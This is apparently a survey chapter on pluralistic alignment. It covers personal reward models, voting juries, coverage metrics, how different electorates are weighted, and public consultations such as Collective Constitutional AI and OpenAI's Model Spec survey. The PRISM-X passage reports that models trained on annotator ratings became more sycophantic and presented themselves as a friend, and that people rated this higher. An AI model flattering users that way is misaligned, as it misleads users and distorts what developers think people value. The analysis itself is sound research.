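| Weight on practical help | Weight on religious comfort | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
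| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Training fits the basis functions and everyone's weights together. For a new person, the developer keeps the basis functions fixed and estimates only that person's weights. Real basis functions are learned from the data and may not have a meaning as clear as "religious comfort". The method also doesn't allow negative weights, so unless some basis function already rewards leaving religion out, it can't represent someone who is hurt by religious messages.

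Bose and colleagues tested how well the method predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data:

| Dataset | Typical comparisons from each new person | One pooled reward model | Personal reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated people) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The test in the last row favours the method because the researchers simulated the people in it as weighted sums of ten reward models. The PRISM result is more impressive, although two rival personalisation methods predicted new people's choices on PRISM less accurately than the pooled model did.

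Other methods need little data too. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents a method that chooses the questions that would most reduce uncertainty about a new user's weights, and reports that it beat a standard reward model after five answers. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each weight as well as a best guess. In simulations that followed their assumptions, the 90% ranges contained the true value about 89% of the time after 10 or 25 comparisons. Developers could use such ranges to see when they have too little data to treat someone as devout or secular.

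### Do people prefer a model trained on their own ratings?

PRISM-X provides a test with real people, in which 530 PRISM annotators returned to rank four models. Kirk and colleagues trained one Llama model on all the annotators' pooled ratings, and a second that also learned a short numerical code for each person. The third was Llama as Meta released it, and the fourth received a description of the person in its prompt.

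| Model | Chosen for the best first reply | Rating after a conversation, compared with the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a personal code | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Released model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personal codes raised ratings by only about 1.5 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, beyond the gain from pooled training. The two trained models did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after a conversation. The pooled model may already adapt somewhat to each person, because people's prompts contain some information about what they want. The personal descriptions did badly partly because they led to shorter replies, and annotators tended to favour longer ones.

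Both trained models were also more sycophantic than the others and more likely to present themselves as a friend. Annotators rated conversations with these traits higher. A developer who judges personalisation by immediate ratings could therefore mistake flattery for a better fit with someone's values.

### A jury of reward models

Personal reward models can also vote. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a system that works in three stages:

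1. Learn basis functions from a large dataset, along with a set of weights for each annotator.
2. For each prompt, have a language model write varied candidate answers. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the one the user receives.
3. As values change, collect a small number of comparisons from new people, estimate their weights on the same basis functions, and add them to the pool of jurors.

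The third stage is meant to prevent value lock-in, where a widely used system keeps applying the values of the period that produced it. Freedman gives the example of an AI built in 1956 that still follows the social norms of that time.

To demonstrate the system, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Their preferences came from hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns, including care, equality, authority and purity. After 20 comparisons from each person, the estimated reward models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft.

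When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. The choice of rule mattered more for juries drawn equally from all three centuries. On gender equality and marriage, their most frequent winner was the 16th-century jury's favourite under plurality voting and instant runoff, but the 20th-century jury's favourite under the Borda and Copeland rules. The result also depended on which jurors happened to be drawn. On gender equality, the most common winner under each rule won in between 55% and 67% of 200 mixed juries.

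These results depend on invented people and only three questions, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show that it tracks real moral change. Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury's values can lag behind the population's. If values move by at most δ a year and the jury includes everyone recruited over the past n years, the delay contributes at most (n − 1)δ/2 to the error. Keeping jurors for five years instead of one therefore adds at most 2δ to the error, but it also makes the jury five times larger, which reduces sampling error. The limit covers only changes that the original basis functions can express, so if people come to care about something that none of those functions measures, new jurors cannot vote for it.

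### Choices the methods leave open

Someone still has to decide which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people and setting a minimum level of support, but they warn that a poorly chosen range of views can create false balance by giving a fringe claim the same standing as a well-supported one. Stating how much support each view has would help prevent this.

Removing extreme reward models from an ensemble raises the same problem. Halpern and colleagues score each reward model by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator. In the condolence example, with each pair equally common, the reward models for the 60%, 30% and 10% groups score 0.30, 0.43 and 0.70. Dropping any model that scores more than twice the lowest value would remove the religious group's model. The remaining models all rank y above z, so the ensemble no longer represents the 10% who disagree.

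The developer must next decide how often the system should give each view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) points out that equal shares for views, like equal weights for groups, depend on where the developer draws the boundaries between them. Splitting z into Christian and Muslim versions would raise the share of religious messages from a third to half. Shares proportional to population avoid this effect, but the smallest groups' views then rarely appear.

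Some decisions also need a single outcome. A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, and choosing at random would treat identical posts differently. An ensemble or a set of personal reward models can show how people disagree, but the developer still needs an aggregation rule, such as max-min. Freedman's jury at least makes that rule visible, since anyone with access can check how each juror ranked the options.

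Personalisation can also hide disagreement from users. Suppose 60% of users prefer x, 30% prefer y and 10% prefer z, and a model gives each user their favourite answer. Across all conversations, the mix of answers is the same as the distributional model's, but no user sees a view they don't already hold. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can be pluralistic across a population and still mirror each user's opinion.

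In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that a model's answer covers fewer views when the prompt reveals what the user believes. They broke people's online answers to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims the model's answer covered.

How much this matters depends on the subject. A mourner who gets only the kind of comfort they want has probably lost nothing, but someone deciding how to vote on abortion may need to know why others disagree. Halpern and colleagues favour small ensembles partly because a limited set of perspectives is less likely to create echo chambers than a model fitted to each person. Developers could also let users choose. In PRISM-X, people rated the acceptability of methods that use their explicit judgments and stated preferences at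 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics.

### What would count as evidence?

Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim of pluralism must specify both the aim and the human reference, meaning the people whose judgments define success. Their hypothetical example has two groups of equal size choosing between answers A and B:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
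|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's prediction | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Error | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across answers. The model matches the whole population perfectly while getting each group backwards. A developer who reported only the last column could truthfully say the model reproduced public opinion, but anyone who used the model to represent either group would be badly misled.

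A small error can also hide a missing view. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and the model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model has left out an answer that one person in ten gave. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking rare answers separately.

A fair test of a steerable model compares its answers with the group's real ones, both before and after steering. The usual mistake is to count any change as success. Suppose 55% of a group supports a policy, and a model supports it 50% of the time by default and 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of that group. The instruction has an effect, but it increases the error from 5 points to 35. The test should also include questions on which groups agree, to check whether the model stereotypes them by showing differences that don't exist.

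Overton pluralism needs two measures:

coverage = views people hold that the model includes / all views people hold

validity = views people hold that the model includes / all views the model includes

A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate, but its validity would fall if some of those were positions nobody holds. Someone also has to decide when two differently worded statements express the same view. Automated judges may do this badly, since *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains.

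### How much of the range do models cover?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 contested questions in their own words, then rated how well eight models' replies represented their perspective. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers grouped those who voted alike. A model covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

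On average, the models covered 39% of the views on a question. The best replies from all eight models together covered 69%. Weighting each view by the number of people who held it raised the average to 48%, but a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%. Seven of the eight models scored lower than that, so they often failed to represent even the most common view.

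The two measures can give the same reply very different scores. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only two of them, the most popular (held by 61% of people) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 33% if each viewpoint counted equally and 66% if each person did.

About 60 people answered each question, so a view held by 5% of them depends on the ratings of about three people. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are several generations old, and a newer model could score much higher. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to cover several views worked better than prompting it to do so, but the study measured coverage with automated tools and did not ask people whether they felt represented.

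Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with an existing measure of political slant and found that models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted. With only seven models, the pattern could easily be due to chance, but it is plausible because a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out most people's reasons.

### What researchers have hardly tested

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Only 29 named both a pluralistic aim and a real group of people whose judgments defined success. The table shows how many of those 29 addressed each combination. The counts add up to 38 because some works addressed more than one.

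| Aim | General population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The counts depend on the review's strict criteria, so a zero does not prove that nobody has worked on a problem. The zero for steerable models is partly due to classification, because an instruction to adopt a perspective rarely refers to the whole population. The table excludes personalisation for individuals. Predicting what one user likes does not show that a system represents disagreement among many users.

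The two zeros in the first row matter more because they mean the review found no eligible study of whether a model's range of views looks complete to people in a particular country or subgroup. Hindu and Muslim mourners, for example, might not recognise their own traditions in an answer to the grief prompt that seems to cover religion because it suggests talking to a priest. Wu and Bodhwani propose putting the same question to several well-sampled groups and recording which views each group holds or considers reasonable.

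Such a study would need far more people from small groups than current datasets contain. PRISM has 21 widowed annotators. If half of them felt a reply represented their view, the typical sampling error would be about 11 percentage points, so the true share among widowed people could easily be 40% or 60%.

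## Who should decide whose views count?

Anyone who claims that a model represents people's views has to specify which people. An aggregation rule can't determine this, because it takes a list of voters and a set of ballots as inputs, so someone has already decided who is on the list and what counts as a ballot.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, separates three decisions that designers face:

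- Standing: whose views the system takes into account.
- Measurement: how the designers find out what those views are.
- Aggregation: how they combine the views into one.

Social choice theorists have concentrated on aggregation, but the other two decisions can change the result just as much. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied this person's driving would speed, while one that followed their view of how people ought to drive would save energy. Either could be said to reflect the person's real view. Chatbot developers have the same problem. PRISM's returning annotators gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, but probably few of them would have asked for flattery.

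Baum argues that designers can't avoid such ethical choices by having the AI learn its values from society, because the system needs some starting rule about whom to learn from and how. Elections also need a starting rule about who can vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum still sees some merit in the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. But consulting the public only reduces how far designers impose their own views, because designers still decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them.

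### Five possible electorates

A product's users have an obvious claim to have their views counted. They read the answers and know whether an answer helped, and a bad default wastes their time or distresses them. In the condolence example, the mourner has far more at stake than anyone else. Users are also the easiest people to consult.

Users' claim is weaker when an answer affects other people. Baum points out that passengers may want a self-driving car to go faster while everyone else bears the pollution, and one study found that programming alone could change such a car's energy efficiency by 13%. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot for propaganda aimed at particular voters, counting only the user's views leaves out those voters. Heavy users can also outweigh the rest. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority soon taught it to be obscene.

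One option is to count the views of a nation's adults, who already share laws, courts and a public debate in which they can challenge a decision. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that Americans have used ideas of fairness from their own legal system to criticise algorithms that recommend parole. A national electorate is also practical, because researchers can check a sample against census figures. However, people in many countries usually use the same model, and an electorate of adults leaves out the young. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, according to Baum.

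Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect. This choice follows most directly from the idea that people deserve a say in what happens to them, and it includes the voters in the propaganda example. They suggest that other people could speak for those who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children and animals. But nobody can list everyone affected. Different prompts affect different people, some only slightly, and Baum adds that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today.

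People with special knowledge can see consequences that others miss. A clinician who treats suicidal patients may recognise danger in a kind-sounding reply that a random sample of the public might miss. People whom a system is especially likely to harm are also well placed to recognise those harms, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *Collective Constitutional AI*. These are good reasons to give such people more influence over questions they know about. But a grief counsellor's training does not settle whether a stranger's condolence message should mention God. Giving experts more influence also requires someone to decide who counts as an expert.

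The case for consulting all of humanity is that a few companies set AI defaults for users almost everywhere, and neither the programmers nor any nationality has an obvious right to a larger say in them. Gabriel adds that advanced AI may be hard to divide into national versions, much as the internet's basic design has remained influential despite governments' efforts to localise it. But a global vote would let people with no stake in a local dispute decide it, and the largest populations would usually win.

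Whose views should count most depends on what is being decided. Users have the best claim to decide questions of tone and personal comfort, but people outside the conversation have a better claim when an answer could harm them. A developer who uses one pool of annotators for every prompt gives the same people authority over both kinds of decision.

Whichever group's views count, people may try to change who belongs to it or what its members think. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI system based on society's aggregate values by altering those values or even who makes up the society, with genocide as the extreme case. If only users' views count, a company could do something much milder by changing where it sells its product.

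### One person, one group or one country?

Suppose a developer has decided to consult everyone in India (about 1.45 billion people) and France (about 68 million). For illustration, assume that 95% of Indians and 50% of French people are religious, and that a condolence message mentioning faith appeals to 60% of religious people and 20% of everyone else. The message then appeals to 58% of people in India and 40% in France.

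| What counts equally | Support for mentioning faith | How often the trained model does so |
|---|---|---|
| Each person | 57% | 95% |
| Each country | 49% | 40% |
| Religious and non-religious people as groups | 40% | 2% |

The last column again assumes that β is 0.1 and that both messages are equally likely at the start.

If every person counts equally, France has less than 5% of the weight and hardly affects the result. If the two countries count equally, each French person has about 21 times the influence of each Indian. If the religious and non-religious groups count equally, each non-religious person has about 13 times the influence of each religious person.

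People usually defend unequal votes as a way to protect minorities. Baum explains that the founders agreed in 1787 to give each US state two senators, whatever its population, to protect small states. But a small country is only one kind of minority. On these assumptions, India has about 72 million non-religious people, more than the population of France. If the two countries count equally, these Indians hold 2.5% of the weight and the French hold 50%.

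A developer can decide whose views count without noticing. The YouGov survey behind the Community Alignment project, for example, recruited equal numbers of people in each of five countries, including India and France. That is a sensible way to compare countries, but pooling the answers without weights would give each country the same influence regardless of population.

One compromise is to weight each country by the square root of its population. India then has 82% of the weight, each French person counts 4.6 times as much as each Indian, and support for mentioning faith is 55%. No theorem shows that this is fairer than the other weightings. Equal weight per person is easier to justify as a default, because departing from it requires a reason why a particular border or group matters to the question. There may be such a reason in a dispute over how to describe a small country's history,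 but it is harder to find one for condolence messages.

### Principles, votes or roles

Gabriel doubts that adding up preferences can settle what a model should do. People's preferences are often inconsistent and depend on how a choice is described, and maximising their satisfaction ignores how benefits are distributed. Designers should not look for the one true moral theory either, because reasonable people would still reject it and the designers would be imposing it on them. Gabriel instead proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

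One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people support for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate, since some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The third approach is democratic discussion and voting, which has the advantage that people endorse the result.

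The main weakness of agreed principles is that they are often too vague to settle a dispute. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed on what these meant. Companies produced the largest share, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in writing them. Human rights don't settle whether the grieving user should get the secular message or the one that mentions faith. Nor does the veil of ignorance, because people behind it would still have to choose a welfare function, and max-min and the weighted sum led to different messages in the earlier example.

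Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory openly, because they expect explicit methods to be fairer, to catch mistakes that a narrower group would miss, and to win wider acceptance. Developers already combine people's judgments whenever they train on them, and if they don't choose a method explicitly, they use one that nobody has examined. Voters could elect representatives or delegate their votes instead of deciding everything themselves, and developers could also choose a panel by lottery (sortition).

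This is persuasive as an argument against hidden aggregation. But an open process can still have the wrong electorate, and a majority can vote openly for something unjust. Conitzer and colleagues also expect more accurate answers to factual questions, but that benefit, like Condorcet's jury theorem, is hard to extend to ethical disputes.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. A preference does not capture the values and reasons behind it, some values may not be comparable on a common scale, and rational choice theory provides no test of which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

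Under this approach, a developer working on the grief prompt would ask what a good assistant owes a mourner whose beliefs it does not know, rather than count who likes which message. A plausible standard is to offer practical help and ask before bringing up religion. Many people who disagree about religion could accept that.

The proposal still leaves the problem of standing, because someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. A hospital chaplain and a secular counsellor may also disagree about the role itself. Comparisons are still useful for checking whether people think a model meets the agreed standard. The critique is strongest on what developers should ask people about, and several recent public consultations have asked about rules or reasons as well as responses.

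### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, ran an experiment in which members of the public wrote principles for a language model. They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares responses using written principles, and its choices replace annotators' comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the public can read and debate such principles much more easily than crowdworkers' choices.

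The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it. They turned away people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such participants had produced poor data in a pilot. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so this rule may have excluded a large part of the public.

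Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or all those available if there were fewer, before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. Moderators kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful or offensive statements, and requests that training on principles could not meet, such as keeping up with current events.

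Software then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The formula is a product, like Nash welfare, and it has one factor for each group, regardless of the group's size. In the hypothetical statements below, group A has 65% of the participants.

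| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 86% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20% | 100% | 48% | 0.20 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so only statement 1 would have passed, although statement 2 is just as popular overall. The smaller group can therefore block a principle it dislikes, but statement 3 shows that it cannot add one the larger group dislikes, however much that principle matters to the smaller group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is fair regarding which principles can be added but understates the protection against unwanted ones.

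Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They merged statements that repeated an idea, to avoid giving it extra weight, and reworded each statement as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than it warned against bad behaviour.

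### Did public input change the model?

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

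The public model and the other model also differed on contested subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model more often refused to answer political questions.

Those refusals lowered the public model's match with Americans' opinions by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum on OpinionQA, the survey test that Santurkar and colleagues developed. The participants had asked for impartiality, and an impartial model doesn't answer opinion polls the way people do. A developer who judged public input by how closely a model matches the public's opinions would have counted this as a failure. The result supports the view that what people believe and how they want an assistant to behave are separate things to measure.

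The experiment is good evidence that changing who writes a constitution can change a model, since everything else in the training was the same. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the participants wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated whether models trained this way follow each principle.

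Participants may also agree less than their votes suggest. Votes on the typical statement were about as lopsided as an 87 to 13 split, but people can agree that a model should be "unbiased" and then disagree about which answer is biased. Participants voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

### OpenAI's consultations

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey about the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The survey asked people about particular responses instead of general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States and the rest in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

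Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had selected because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

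The 80% figure does not show that the public approves of the Model Spec. Participants never reviewed the document itself, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the rules. A different model might have applied the same rules differently.

Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a general audience, whatever the topic. Participants supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for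 consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed pending more research and product work.

The survey thus influenced the rules without deciding them. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the proposed changes matched what they meant, and it lists the legitimacy of such a heavily automated process as a concern.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release, shows how a company's summary of its results affects minority views. It contains the criteria that the same participants used to judge responses. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

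One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the model give relevant Islamic context, and another is that it avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version mentions neither religion nor Islam but keeps a criterion about gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

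The method also gave participants' own additions little chance to win support, because nobody else saw or rated them. The full version's scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with 16 ratings scores twice as high as one with a single rating and the same average.

To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries, to rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75% of pairs.

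### Which views may a developer exclude?

All these consultations had limits that the participants did not set. Huang and colleagues' moderators removed hateful statements before anyone could adopt them as principles, and OpenAI kept its restriction on tailored political content despite public support for loosening it.

A developer can exclude people from the electorate or exclude certain behaviour from the model, and these need different justifications. Baum considers whether to leave out violent or antisocial people, as some democracies bar convicted criminals from voting. Enough of them could corrupt the result. But somebody would have to define who is antisocial, and ideas about madness and deviance have changed greatly over time. Excluding people also discards their harmless views, and someone convicted of fraud may still have good judgment about condolence messages.

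Limits on behaviour are easier to defend. Gabriel argues that designers may need to build in constraints against practices that are oppressive or harmful to human life, even where most of a society supports those practices. Participants may also be unable to see the harm. A person who ranks four replies to one prompt cannot judge what would happen if millions of people used the same feature to manipulate voters. This limitation was part of OpenAI's reasoning.

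A company could call a view unsafe because it is unpopular, embarrassing or bad for business. A safety limit is more credible if the developer can say what harm it prevents and to whom, and would apply it to everyone who asked for the same thing. By that test, a ban on instructions for poisoning a reservoir is easy to justify, but a ban on religious condolence messages is not, because a user who dislikes one can ask for another and suffers no comparable harm. Many political and sexual subjects fall in between, and for those the public needs at least to see what the company rejected and why. Safety limits should also stay open to revision because, as Gabriel points out, people in the past accepted serious injustices as normal and we may be doing the same.

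For now, companies set most of these boundaries themselves. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page constitution (Sibarium 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) describes helping to write the constitution as an Anthropic employee.

A government could in principle set the boundary instead, and voters could then remove the people responsible. But it could also use that power to suppress its critics. Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that in the United States, regulating the contents of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

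Recent American policy has relied on voluntary commitments. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the president and the heads of the country's largest AI companies signed a set of safety standards. In October, VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026) described the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves. Under voluntary rules, users who object to a boundary can switch to another company's model, but people who are affected by a model without using it cannot.
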